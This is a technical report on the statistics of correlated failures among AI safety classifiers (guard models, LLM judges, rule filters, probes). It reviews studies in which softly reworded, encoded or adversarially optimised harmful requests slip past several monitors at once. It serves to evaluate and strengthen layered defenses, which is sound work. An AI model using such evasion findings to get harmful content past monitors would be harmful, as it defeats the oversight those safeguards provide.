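The score must exclude the two judges being compared. If it counted only their misses, a score of 0 would mean that both judges caught the case, 1 that exactly one missed it, and 2 that both missed it. No group would contain both joint misses and joint catches, so the product ad would be zero in every group and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would be 0, even for two judges that share half their misses.

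Adding one more classifier to the score doesn't fix this, because ad is still zero in every group. If the score uses five classifiers, including the pair, and all are equally good and independent given difficulty, the odds ratio in each usable group is 0 or ⅓, although it should be 1. Yang therefore left both members of the pair out of the score.

That removes the circularity but leaves a different problem, which is that a score from a few classifiers measures difficulty poorly. In the earlier example, with 10% hard cases, all the dependence comes from difficulty. If the other classifiers also miss 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, the adjusted odds ratio depends on how many of them the tester has:

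| Other classifiers in the score | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| Groups known exactly | 1 |

When cases are scored by how many of two other classifiers miss them, both classifiers catch most of the hard cases, which therefore end up in the same group as the easy ones. A tester who adjusted for this score and found an odds ratio of 3.5 might wrongly conclude that the classifiers being tested share a flaw.

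The difficulty score depends on which other classifiers are used as well as how many. Yang scored difficulty for pairs of judges using the other two judges, and then added the rule filter. This made the score a weaker measure of difficulty, because the filter's misses carry little information about which actions are hard for a judge. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the scoring and on how a "review" verdict was counted.

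### Random-intercept models

A random-intercept model estimates difficulty and each classifier's strength together. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted one to repeated attacks on a language model, first undefended and then behind each of seven safeguards. Their cases were 100 harmful behaviours that an attacker tried to elicit. For defence d and behaviour i, the log odds that an attack succeeds are

α_d + uᵢ

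where α_d depends on the defence and uᵢ is how easily attackers can elicit the behaviour. The uᵢ follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the model estimates their standard deviation. It came out at 2.73, so a behaviour one standard deviation above average has about 15 times the odds of a successful attack.

The model assumes that two defences fail independently given the behaviour, so Alotaibi and Ahmed could calculate the phi that difficulty alone would produce and compare it with the observed phi. They also adjusted for difficulty using only how often attacks succeeded against the undefended model. This second method avoids circularity because no safeguard's results enter the difficulty score, but a request that the undefended model readily answers is not necessarily hard for a classifier to recognise. The first method attributed 83% of the association to difficulty and the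 second 71%.

Two classifiers that each judge every case once don't provide enough data for such a model. Their miss table has three free proportions, and the model has three parameters: a strength for each classifier and the spread of difficulty. Increasing the spread lets the model fit any positive dependence exactly, so difficulty accounts for all of the dependence and there is nothing left to test. For A and B, which share fewer misses than expected, the best fit is a spread of zero. This implies that all cases are equally hard, but only because the model can't represent negative dependence.

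With three or more classifiers, the tester can check whether one pair overlaps more than the common difficulty predicts, but the model still defines difficulty as whatever makes the tested classifiers fail together. If all of them were trained on a public dataset that lacks one type of attack, they will all tend to miss that attack. The model will then rate those cases as difficult, and the adjustment for difficulty will hide the shared flaw that the tester wanted to find. More test cases won't solve this problem. The tester needs a measure of difficulty from outside the group, such as human ratings or classifiers with different training data.

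Another approach is to name the suspected flaw in advance. Yang used only the text of actions to flag those that contained encoded or indirect commands, so the definition of the flaw didn't depend on any classifier's verdicts. Yang then tested whether pairs of judges jointly missed flagged actions more often than other actions of similar difficulty. The pairs jointly missed flagged actions less often, but the comparison included at most three such misses for any pair, so it could rule out only a strong effect.

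### Which dependence to report

A developer deciding whether to deploy a pair of classifiers needs the pooled dependence, because harmful cases that both miss get through whether the cause is difficulty or a shared flaw. Adjusting for difficulty would make the pair in the first table look independent, although the pair lets through 4.9 times as many cases as independence predicts. The adjusted figure is useful for repairing the classifiers. If two guard models share many misses beyond what difficulty explains, changing the training data of one of them might help.

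The pooled figure applies only to the mix of cases in the test. The next table keeps the same two classifiers, with an odds ratio of 1 in each group, and changes only the share of hard cases.

| Share of hard cases | Joint miss rate | Observed/expected joint misses | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 0.21% | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 0.41% | 4.9 | 6.2 |
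| 50% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 4.0% | 1 | 1 |

Two teams could test this pair correctly and still report odds ratios of 6.7 and 2.3 because one collected more hard cases. As the share of hard cases grows, the joint miss rate rises steadily, while the odds ratio rises and then falls. If an attacker learns to send only hard cases, the two classifiers will look independent, but 4% of those cases will get past both.

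A developer who knows each group's share of real traffic can correct for the test set's different mix by multiplying each group's joint miss rate by that share and summing. If half of the test cases are hard but only 5% of real ones are, the joint miss rate in use is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.01% = 0.21%, compared with 2.0% in the test. The developer also has to compute the pooled odds ratio from a table reweighted the same way.

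Training also changes the distribution of difficulty. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose developers retrain both classifiers from the first table until each catches every easy case but does no better on the hard ones. Each miss rate falls from 2.9% to 2.0%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 0.41% to 0.40%. The pooled odds ratio rises from 6.2 to 15, about the same as for Yang's two judges, even though the classifiers still miss hard cases independently of each other.

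## Collecting more informative cases and using classifier scores

Testing on random harmful cases is a slow way to learn how often one classifier catches what another misses. In the running example, only the 20 cases that A missed provided this information about B. A tester can learn more by collecting more cases that A misses, or by using the classifiers' scores, which show how close each case came to being missed. Both methods need an additional assumption, as do the methods for live traffic, where joint misses leave no record.

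### Running B on the cases that A misses

Suppose the tester collects m harmful cases that A misses, and B catches all of them. The 95% upper limit on B's miss rate among cases that A misses is then 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is 5% for 59 cases and 1% for 299. If A's miss rate is well known to be 2%, multiplying it by these limits gives upper limits of 0.1% and 0.02% on the joint miss rate.

The tester can only establish a limit of 1% if B catches nearly all the cases that A misses. If the two classifiers are independent, B misses 3% of those cases. It then has about a one-in-six chance of catching all 59, and the tester should expect nine joint misses in 299 cases. Nine joint misses would still be enough to measure dependence. With an odds ratio of 3, the tester should expect about 25 joint misses.

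If the cases arrive at random, A has to process about 15,000 harmful cases to produce 299 misses. Running both classifiers on all 15,000 and finding no joint misses would give the same limit of 0.02%. Running B only on A's misses therefore requires just as many harmful cases, but B processes 299 of them instead of 15,000. This saving matters if B is an expensive LLM judge or a human reviewer.

Searching for A's misses directly saves much more. A red team can write prompts until enough of them get past A, or a tester can rewrite prompts that A already catches. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* worded each of 647 harmful requests three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing the intent. The guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones, so the indirect wording raised its misses from about 39 to about 550.

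### Adding cases that A catches

Running B only on A's misses gives B's conditional miss rate, but calculating the odds ratio also requires B's miss rate on the cases A catches. The tester can estimate that rate by running B on a random sample of those cases. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, for rare diseases. They recruit people with and without the disease and compare how many in each group had some earlier exposure.

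This oversampling does not systematically change the odds ratio, because collecting more cases for a row multiplies both cells in that row by the same factor, on average, and the factor cancels out of ad/(bc).

Suppose the tester runs B on 300 cases that A missed and 1,500 that A caught, and B misses 25 and 43 of them:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 25 | 275 | 300 |
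| **A catches** | 43 | 1,457 | 1,500 |

The odds ratio is (25 × 1,457)/(275 × 43) = 3.1, and Woolf's formula gives a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.1. With random sampling, both classifiers would have to judge about 15,000 cases to produce 25 joint misses at this level of dependence, whereas here B judged 1,800. Adding catches takes little effort and is worth doing up to a point. With only 300 catches, of which B missed 9, the interval would be wider, from 1.3 to 6.4.

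Oversampling distorts phi and the ratio of observed to expected joint misses, so neither can be taken directly from the table. It also distorts the joint miss rate, which is 25 in 1,800 in the table. To recover the rate in the original population, the tester multiplies A's miss rate in that population by the conditional miss rate, which gives 2% × 25/300 = 0.17%.

The tester could also oversample on B's verdicts, as long as the chance of selecting a case is a factor that depends on A's verdict times a factor that depends on B's. Keeping only the cases that at least one classifier missed breaks this rule. It discards every case in cell d, so the odds ratio is 0 however often the classifiers miss together.

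### When the collected misses are unrepresentative

The factors cancel only if the collected misses resemble the misses that A would make in use. Take the pair from the previous section, whose members each miss 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, with 10% of cases hard. Of the first classifier's natural misses, 69% are hard. A red team might find only one kind, and the tester would then compare the second classifier's record on those with its record on a random sample of catches:

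| Misses collected from the first classifier | Second classifier's conditional miss rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 14% | 6.2 |
| Hard cases only | 20% | 9.5 |
| Easy cases only | 1% | 0.38 |

Collecting more unrepresentative misses narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias. The direction of the bias depends on how the misses were found. If a red team refines each prompt against A until A misses it, the prompts may exploit quirks of A that B doesn't share, and B will look like a better backup than it is. Rewording prompts to hide their intent from every classifier will make B look like a worse backup than it is. For example, the share of prompts flagged by Qwen3Guard, another guard model, also fell from 99% to 40% on the indirect requests that Llama Guard 3 missed so often.

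A tester who knows how common each kind of miss is in real use can reweight the results to match. Otherwise, even a few dozen misses from ordinary testing are a useful check on the larger collected set.

### Loosening the thresholds

If the classifiers produce scores, the tester can also get more joint misses from the same cases by raising the score each classifier needs to flag a case. The dependence between their misses is then easier to measure, and the tester extrapolates it back to the real thresholds.

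Suppose the tester does this with the 1,000 harmful cases in the running example and sets the thresholds so that A and B each miss the same share, q. (These counts are invented too.)

| Share missed by each classifier (q) | Joint misses | Expected if independent | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 40 | 30% |
| 10% | 17 | 10 | 17% |
| 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 10% |

The scores show moderate positive dependence, which we could not detect from the original table because it contained no joint misses. To describe the dependence at miss rates of 2% and 3%, we need to know how the joint miss rate r(q) decreases as q decreases.

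Two coefficients from the study of extreme events describe this. The first is the tail-dependence coefficient χ, the limit of the conditional miss rate r(q)/q as q falls towards zero. If χ is above zero, one classifier will miss some fixed share of the cases the other misses, however good both become. If χ is zero, the conditional miss rate approaches zero as q does, but χ doesn't measure how fast.

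Ledford and Tawn proposed a second coefficient, η, in the 1990s to fill that gap. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) explains that most practical estimates until then had assumed χ was above zero. In their model, the joint miss rate behaves like

r(q) ≈ L(q) × q^(1/η)

where L(q) changes so slowly that the power of q dominates. Independent classifiers have r(q) = q², so η is ½. *Extremal dependence* (2011) describes values below ½ as negative association and values between ½ and 1 as positive association that still fades in the tail. If η is 1 and L(q) doesn't shrink to zero, χ is above zero and the dependence persists.

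Setting L(q) to 1 shows how much η matters:

| Miss rate of each classifier | Joint rate, η = 0.5 | Joint rate, η = 0.75 | Joint rate, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.22% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If the two classifiers have equal miss rates and L(q) is 1, Yang's number of multiplication-equivalent layers equals 1/η. Yang's two judges amount to 1.32 such layers, which corresponds to an η of 0.76.

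### Extrapolating to the real thresholds

We can estimate η from two rows of the table of loosened thresholds. Between q = 20% and q = 5%, the miss rate falls by a factor of 4 and the number of joint misses by a factor of 12, so the exponent 1/η is ln 12/ln 4 = 1.79 and η is 0.56. A more efficient estimator uses all 60 joint misses at the loosest setting, q = 20%. For each one, we find the smallest q at which both classifiers miss it and take the logarithm of 20% divided by that q. The average of these logarithms estimates η, with a standard error of roughly η/√60, or 0.07.

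At the real thresholds, the geometric mean of the miss rates is 2.4%, and an η of 0.56 predicts a joint miss rate of 0.14%, more than twice the rate under independence. Allowing for two standard errors in η gives a range from about 0.04% to 0.30%. The upper end is no lower than the 0.30% limit the tester already had from observing zero joint misses in 1,000 cases, and that limit requires no assumption about the tail. Here the scores add a nonzero estimate and evidence about the direction of the dependence.

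A single average miss rate is reasonable when the two classifiers miss 2% and 3% of cases, but crude when they miss 0.1% and 10%. *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013) extends Ledford and Tawn's model to such pairs by letting the two thresholds become extreme at different speeds, with an exponent that depends on the ratio of the speeds.

The latent bivariate-normal model behind the tetrachoric correlation gives another way to extrapolate. The three rows of loosened thresholds give correlations of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19, which are close enough that a single value of about 0.2 is plausible. This check needs more than one miss table, because the model can fit any single table exactly.

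The next table compares the predictions with a more cautious rule, under which the conditional miss rate stops falling at the 10% observed for q = 5%. The last column shows the results if the developer also adopts stricter thresholds, so that each classifier misses only 0.1%.

| Assumption about the tail | Joint misses per million at the real thresholds | Joint misses per million if each misses 0.1% |
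|---|---|---|
| Independence | 600 | 1 |
| Power law with η = 0.56 | 1,400 | 5 |
| Bivariate normal with correlation 0.2 | 1,600 | 7 |
| Conditional miss rate stays at 10% | 2,400 | 100 |

A short extrapolation from 5% to 2.4% doesn't depend much on the choice of model. At 0.1%, the cautious rule predicts 20 times as many joint misses as the power law, and the 1,000 cases contain almost no information about which prediction is closer.

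The normal model also assumes that the conditional miss rate eventually vanishes, because any correlation ρ below 1 implies that η is (1 + ρ)/2 and χ is zero. It therefore cannot represent a blind spot that both classifiers share completely, whereas Ledford and Tawn's model can because it allows η to be 1.

### How the extrapolation fails

All of these models assume that the pattern at loose thresholds continues where there are no data. Suppose that one harmful case in a thousand is in an encoding that neither classifier can decode, so both always give it their lowest scores, and that the classifiers are independent on everything else. The joint miss rate is then 4.1% when each classifier misses 20%, and 1.1% when each misses 10%. Those two rates give an η of 0.52, close to the value for independence, and predict a joint miss rate of 0.013% when each classifier misses 1%. The true rate is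 0.11%, eight times as high, and when each classifier misses 0.1%, every miss is a joint miss.

A test of 1,000 cases would contain about one encoded case, and the tester would probably take it for a coincidence. The best protection is to read the cases that both classifiers score lowest and look for a common cause, since the tester can't find one by fitting a formula to the other 999 cases.

Dependence can also weaken in the tail. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) estimated both coefficients for three variables in a data-analysis competition. The conditional rates fell towards zero as the threshold rose, and the estimates of η stayed far from 1. Extrapolating the conditional rate from a moderate threshold into the tail would have overestimated how often the extremes occurred together.

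The dependence between two real classifiers can change with their thresholds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard jointly missed 163 of 344 requests at one pair of thresholds, against 149 expected under independence. At a second pair, where both guards flagged more of the same requests, they jointly missed 108, against about 79 expected. η rose from 0.56 to 0.64, so extrapolating from the first pair would have predicted too few joint misses at the second. Each guard still missed around half of the requests or more, so misses were far from rare, and the comparison is only evidence that η can change with the threshold.

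Some classifiers don't produce usable scores. A rule filter either matches or doesn't, and an LLM judge may return only a verdict. Numerical scores can also be too tightly bunched for a tester to fit a smooth tail to them. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard are so close to 1 that the threshold for flagging 1% of harmless prompts is within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise decides some verdicts at that threshold, and between 17% and 25% of the verdicts there changed from run to run.

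### Live traffic, where nobody sees the joint misses

After deployment, a developer learns about a harmful request only if something flags it. If A and B both run on all traffic and reviewers remove the false alarms, the developer can count b, c and d from the logs, but not a. Researchers who use capture-recapture methods, which estimate the size of a population by sampling it twice, have the same gap in their data.

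The two-sample estimate, which Petersen introduced in 1896, assumes an odds ratio of 1 and sets the unobserved number of joint misses to bc/d, which gave 0.63 for A and B. For any other odds ratio ψ, the estimate is ψbc/d. If A and B were as dependent as Yang's two judges, whose ψ was 15.2, the estimate from the same logs would be 9.6 joint misses.

The logs contain three counts, and every value of the dependence parameter ψ fits them perfectly. The dependence between two classifiers therefore cannot be estimated from only the cases that at least one of them flags. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) make this point for capture-recapture in general. Every estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and they argue that researchers who cannot justify any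 such assumption for a dataset should not publish an estimate from it.

One example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, for which four organisations' lists recorded 4,400 deaths. The estimate is 9,691 if two of the lists were independent, and 12,942 if the odds ratio between them was 1.43 instead of 1. A different, commonly used assumption about all four lists gives 16,941.

For safety classifiers, assuming independence probably makes the estimate too low. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, which makes them positively dependent. Blatant requests similarly make the classifiers positively dependent, because both flag them.

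Grouping cases by difficulty can improve the estimate of joint misses. In the previous section's table of 100,000 easy and hard cases, the pair had 409 joint misses. The formula bc/d gives 66 when applied to the whole table. Applied to each group separately, it gives 9 for the easy cases and 400 for the hard ones, which add up to the correct total. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this approach with many measured characteristics in place of two groups. The method still assumes that two of the lists are independent among cases with the same characteristics. The easy and hard groups satisfy that assumption because we constructed the example that way.

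### What a third detector adds

A third detector, C, exposes some of the joint misses of A and B. Among the harmful cases that C catches, all four cells of the miss table are visible, so the developer can calculate an odds ratio for A and B. Suppose the logs show:

| | Both A and B miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C catches | 3 | 17 | 27 | 903 |
| C misses | unknown | 6 | 8 | 30 |

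Without C, the estimate would be 23 × 35/933 = 0.86 joint misses, but C has already found three. The odds ratio in the first row is 5.9. If it is the same in the second row, the unknown cell is 5.9 × 6 × 8/30 = 9.4. A and B would then have about 12 joint misses, and C would also have missed about nine of them.

This estimate assumes that A and B are equally dependent whether or not C catches the case. That is a weaker assumption than independence, but just as untestable. It fails if all three detectors share a blind spot, because those cases don't appear in the logs. The estimate of 9.4 is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 52, because the variance of its logarithm includes the reciprocals of small counts, as in Woolf's formula.

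More detectors allow more complicated models, but the assumptions become harder to judge. With four, the equivalent assumption is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that such assumptions are hard to interpret with more than three lists. Another option is to assume that cases fall into hidden classes, such as easy and hard, within which the detectors are independent. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that the data can determine such a model only if there are at least twice as many detectors as classes, so even two classes require four detectors.

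### What a random audit adds

In a random audit, people review a sample of all traffic, including requests that no classifier flagged. The sampling is independent of A and B by design, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how the classifiers relate. Every harmful request in the sample can go into a complete miss table, including cell a. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) studied estimation from three samples when two are independent, a condition that an audit can satisfy. Its estimators performed well in simulations where that condition held.

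Random sampling requires many reviews because most traffic is harmless. If reviewers check 3,000 random requests that passed both classifiers and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of such requests is 0.1%, or 1,000 per million. Lowering the limit to 10 per million would take about 300,000 reviews, again with nothing harmful found.

Reviewers can check a larger share of the requests that are likely to be joint misses, such as those that scored just below both thresholds. The estimate stays unbiased if every request has a known, non-zero chance of review and reviewers weight each harmful request they find by the inverse of that chance. If they review one in 10 borderline requests and one in 10,000 of the rest, each harmful request counts as 10 in the first group and 10,000 in the second, so a single one found in the second group would dominate the estimate. Skipping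 the second group would avoid this problem, but would require assuming that the group contains no joint misses.

An audit also depends on its reviewers. If they overlook the same disguised requests as the classifiers, or rely on an LLM judge to decide what is harmful, the audit will undercount joint misses.

### Estimating errors from agreement alone

Some methods go further and estimate error rates without any labels. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from how often two classifiers agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

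a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the separate error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both are wrong. Errors here include false alarms as well as misses.

Two classifiers provide one equation with three unknowns. If there are three classifiers whose errors are independent, each joint rate is a product, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The three pairs then give three equations for three error rates. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third isolates one classifier:

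(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

The classifiers must also do better than chance, because we can't tell from agreement rates alone whether all three are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Unless we assume independence, N classifiers leave N more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues choose the one in which the errors are as independent as the agreement rates allow. This can be a sensible way to estimate accuracy, but it is a poor way to test whether two classifiers are dependent, because the chosen solution is the one with the least dependence that fits the data.

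The method was tested on four classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as city or food, and its estimates were checked against about 20,000 labelled examples in each of 15 categories. When it used three of the classifiers and assumed their errors were independent, its estimates of their error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. Using all four and choosing the solution with the least dependence reduced this to 0.49 points, and the estimates of the pairs' joint error rates were off by 0.31 points. In the labelled data, joint errors were roughly nine times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, even though the system's designers had tried to make them independent.

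The method is far too coarse for classifiers as good as A and B. Its average error of 0.31 percentage points, though impressive for a method that uses no labels, is about five times the 0.06% joint miss rate that A and B would have if they were independent.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, objects that when errors are independent within each label, they are usually not independent overall. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and two classifiers each miss 10% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the others, independently within each group. Each has an overall error rate of 5.5%, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 0.30% of requests. They are both wrong on 0.51%. This is the effect of varying difficulty again, with harmful requests as the harder group.

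The paper misquotes the square root in Platanios and colleagues' solution, but its objection also applies to the correct formula. In the paper's synthetic example, three classifiers are independent within each label and have overall error rates of 31%, 20% and 28%. The agreement formula estimates them as 30%, 16% and 32%. The formula is correct when errors are independent across all cases, but that assumption is less natural than independence within each label.

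Corrada-Emmanuel's alternative uses all eight vote patterns that three classifiers can produce. If the errors are independent within each label, the share of cases with a given label solves a quadratic equation whose coefficients come entirely from the vote counts. The test has a finite number of cases, so this share must be a ratio of whole numbers. An irrational or imaginary solution therefore proves that the errors were not independent on that test.

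This alarm has limited use because an irrational answer doesn't distinguish a serious failure from ordinary noise. In one test on census data, with 400 of 1,000 items in the first class, correlated errors produced an imaginary answer, which is a clear warning. In two other tests, the answers were real but irrational, although one estimate was 211 items instead of 400 and the other was a fairly good 362. Noise can make the answer irrational because even classifiers that are independent in the long run will almost always show some small correlation in a finite sample.

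Other methods use different information. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariances between classifiers' verdicts, which have a simple product structure when errors are independent within each label. The Hui-Walter method, from epidemiology, compares populations with different shares of positive cases. Two classifiers and two populations give six free proportions, just enough to estimate two shares of harmful cases, two miss rates and two false-alarm rates, but not dependence as well. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) notes that an adaptation of the method to classifiers also assumes they are independent. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical constraints between categories. If a classifier puts one item into two mutually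 exclusive categories, at least one of the verdicts must be wrong.

Agreement rates are more reliable when labelled tests have already established each classifier's own error rate. The first agreement equation then gives the joint error rate as (a₁₂ − 1 + e₁ + e₂)/2, with no assumption about dependence. But an error of 0.1 percentage points in either classifier's rate shifts the result by 0.05 points, almost as much as the whole 0.06%. Joint errors also include harmless requests that both classifiers wrongly flag, and these may be the majority in ordinary traffic.

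## What has been measured on AI safety classifiers

Three studies published between August and October 2026 measured how often AI safeguards fail together. They found many joint failures, mainly because the safeguards failed often. No study reports a pair in which both safeguards miss as few cases as A and B do, so there is very little direct evidence about rare joint misses.

### Rules and judges that check agent actions

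The real miss tables used earlier come from Yang, who tested five classifiers on 560 harmful agent actions. The classifiers were the rule filter and four LLM judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Opus is the judge in both earlier tables, and Haiku is the second judge. The judges saw the text of each action but not its human-written description, which often named the threat.

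The next table shows the joint misses for all ten pairs. The numbers in brackets are the joint misses expected if the two classifiers missed cases independently, calculated from the published miss rates.

| Pair | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and GPT-5.5 | 2 (1.1) | 10 (7.7) |
| Rule filter and Haiku | 9 (7.9) | 14 (10.6) |
| Rule filter and Opus | 7 (7.9) | 7 (8.5) |
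| Rule filter and Sonnet | 10 (12.7) | 14 (14.9) |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 (0.8) | 31 (7.5) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 (0.8) | 27 (6.0) |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 (1.4) | 32 (10.5) |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (6.2) | 35 (8.3) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 (10.0) | 52 (14.5) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 (10.0) | 53 (11.7) |

Yang applied Fisher's exact test to each of the ten pairs and corrected for multiple comparisons. Dependence was significant in all six pairs of judges and in none of the four pairs that included the rule filter. Both results hold however "review" is counted.

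Using judges from different companies did not restore independence. Yang ran a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the actions. Paired with each of the other judges, it was worth 1.26 to 1.34 multiplication-equivalent layers, about the same as two Claude models. Paired with the rule filter, it was worth 1.83. (These figures count "review" as a miss.)

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 harmful actions. Counting those answers as misses raises its total from 8 to 55 and its phi with Haiku from 0.25 to 0.41. Yang concludes that GPT-5.5, which had been the least correlated judge, is then like the others. But the odds ratio for the same pair falls from 28 to 13. When GPT-5.5 had 8 misses and Haiku had 59, phi could not have exceeded 0.35, so the low phi was mostly a result of unequal miss rates.

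### Monitors that check softly worded requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compares seven monitors: four guard models, two probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. The analysis of pairs uses the 344 of 647 harmful requests that the protected model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Each pair's thresholds were set so that the two monitors together flagged at most 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

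Each entry gives the observed joint misses, followed by the number expected under independence:

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Latent Guard | Qwen3Guard | Attention probe | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard** | 163 / 149 | 194 / 177 | 203 / 180 | 205 / 186 | 210 / 195 | 219 / 210 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | | 190 / 192 | 208 / 208 | 201 / 203 | 218 / 215 | 216 / 216 |
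| **Latent Guard** | | | 245 / 242 | 250 / 236 | 261 / 246 | 263 / 266 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | | | | 275 / 256 | 274 / 269 | 299 / 288 |
| **Attention probe** | | | | | 276 / 261 | 293 / 283 |
| **Linear probe** | | | | | | 296 / 297 |

Fifteen of the 21 pairs miss together more often than independence predicts, four less often, and two exactly as often. The ratio of observed to predicted joint misses ranges from 0.99 to 1.13, and it can't go much higher when monitors miss this many requests. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have the highest ratio, 1.13, and the maximum possible for that pair was about 1.2.

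The published intervals also understate the evidence of dependence. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the 95% interval for the number of joint misses runs from 145 to 180, which includes the 149 expected under independence. But that interval also reflects uncertainty about how many requests each monitor misses in total. If we hold those totals fixed, as Fisher's test does, the standard deviation under independence is at most about 4, so the observed count, which is 14 above the expected number, is more than three standard deviations above it. By the same rough calculation, 13 of the 21 pairs have joint-miss counts more than two standard deviations above the number expected.

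In most pairs that include gpt-oss-safeguard, the two monitors' misses are nearly independent. Noise may partly explain this, because many of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts change from run to run, and random misses don't correlate with another monitor's misses.

All 344 requests are ones that the model answers when they are softly worded, so they probably vary less in difficulty than harmful requests in general. Less variation makes the monitors' misses less dependent, so the same monitors' misses might overlap more on a mixture of blunt and soft requests.

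### Failing on the same behaviour or the same input

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with adversarially optimised prompts for 100 harmful behaviours. Phi was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of safeguards they could measure.

In an earlier version of their paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed did not repeat the attacks with different random seeds. In the revised version, which has three independent runs, they explain that the safeguards had previously shared one stream of random numbers. Two safeguards that blocked nothing would therefore have faced the same prompts and got nearly the same results, whatever their design. Yang compares the judges' correlations with the earlier version's range of 0.30 to 0.75, so that comparison is out of date.

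In both versions, a safeguard fails if the model gives a harmful answer despite it, so a failure depends on the model as well as the safeguard. Two of the seven safeguards change how the model responds instead of flagging anything, so they are not classifiers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and checked whether two safeguards failed on the same behaviour, though not necessarily on the same prompt. To measure how much overlap the attack would produce by itself, they also attacked the unprotected model in three independent runs and calculated phi between each pair of runs. The values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620.

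Two attacks on a model with no safeguards therefore succeed on largely the same behaviours. For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Ten pairs were below the baseline of 0.620, and five were above it by at most 0.026. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that their experiment can't attribute the overlap to similarities between safeguards. They don't claim that the safeguards are independent, since a phi of 0.6 is far from zero.

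All seven safeguards then received the same 800 prompts, to test whether any two failed on the same input. One filter and one probe had a phi of 1.000, meaning their failures matched exactly, but this was because neither blocked any prompts. With either in place, the model behaved as it would have with no safeguard and gave harmful answers to the same 588 prompts.

If we count each harmful answer as a miss, the table has 588 cases in cell a, 212 in cell d and none in the other two, so the odds ratio is infinite. If we instead count each unblocked prompt as a miss, both classifiers missed all 800 cases and the odds ratio is undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, because otherwise a tester can mistake two inactive safeguards for two that share a specific weakness.

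### Results with few or no joint failures

Yang's 560 actions include 129 from the benchmark used to tune the rule filter. On those 129, the rule filter had no joint misses with any of the four judges, so Yang gives only a lower limit on the number of multiplication-equivalent layers for these pairs. Yang calculates that limit from the exact upper limit on the joint miss rate, which is 2.8% for 0 joint misses in 129 actions.

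The lower limits range from 1.39 to 1.56 layers when "review" counts as a miss. These limits rule out complete overlap, which would give values between 1.04 and 1.16, but they don't show independence. The filter missed 8 of the 129 actions and Opus missed 11. Independent classifiers with those totals would have 0.7 joint misses on average, and none 48% of the time. Yang says that this set cannot distinguish between combinations of classifiers.

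Yang also treats any result based on five or fewer joint misses as supporting bounds only. For example, the rule filter and GPT-5.5 share two misses if "review" counts as a catch. With so few joint misses, the estimate of 1.80 layers has a 95% interval from 1.39 to 2.47. The lower end is almost at 1.36, the value for complete overlap, and the upper end is well above 2, the value for independence.

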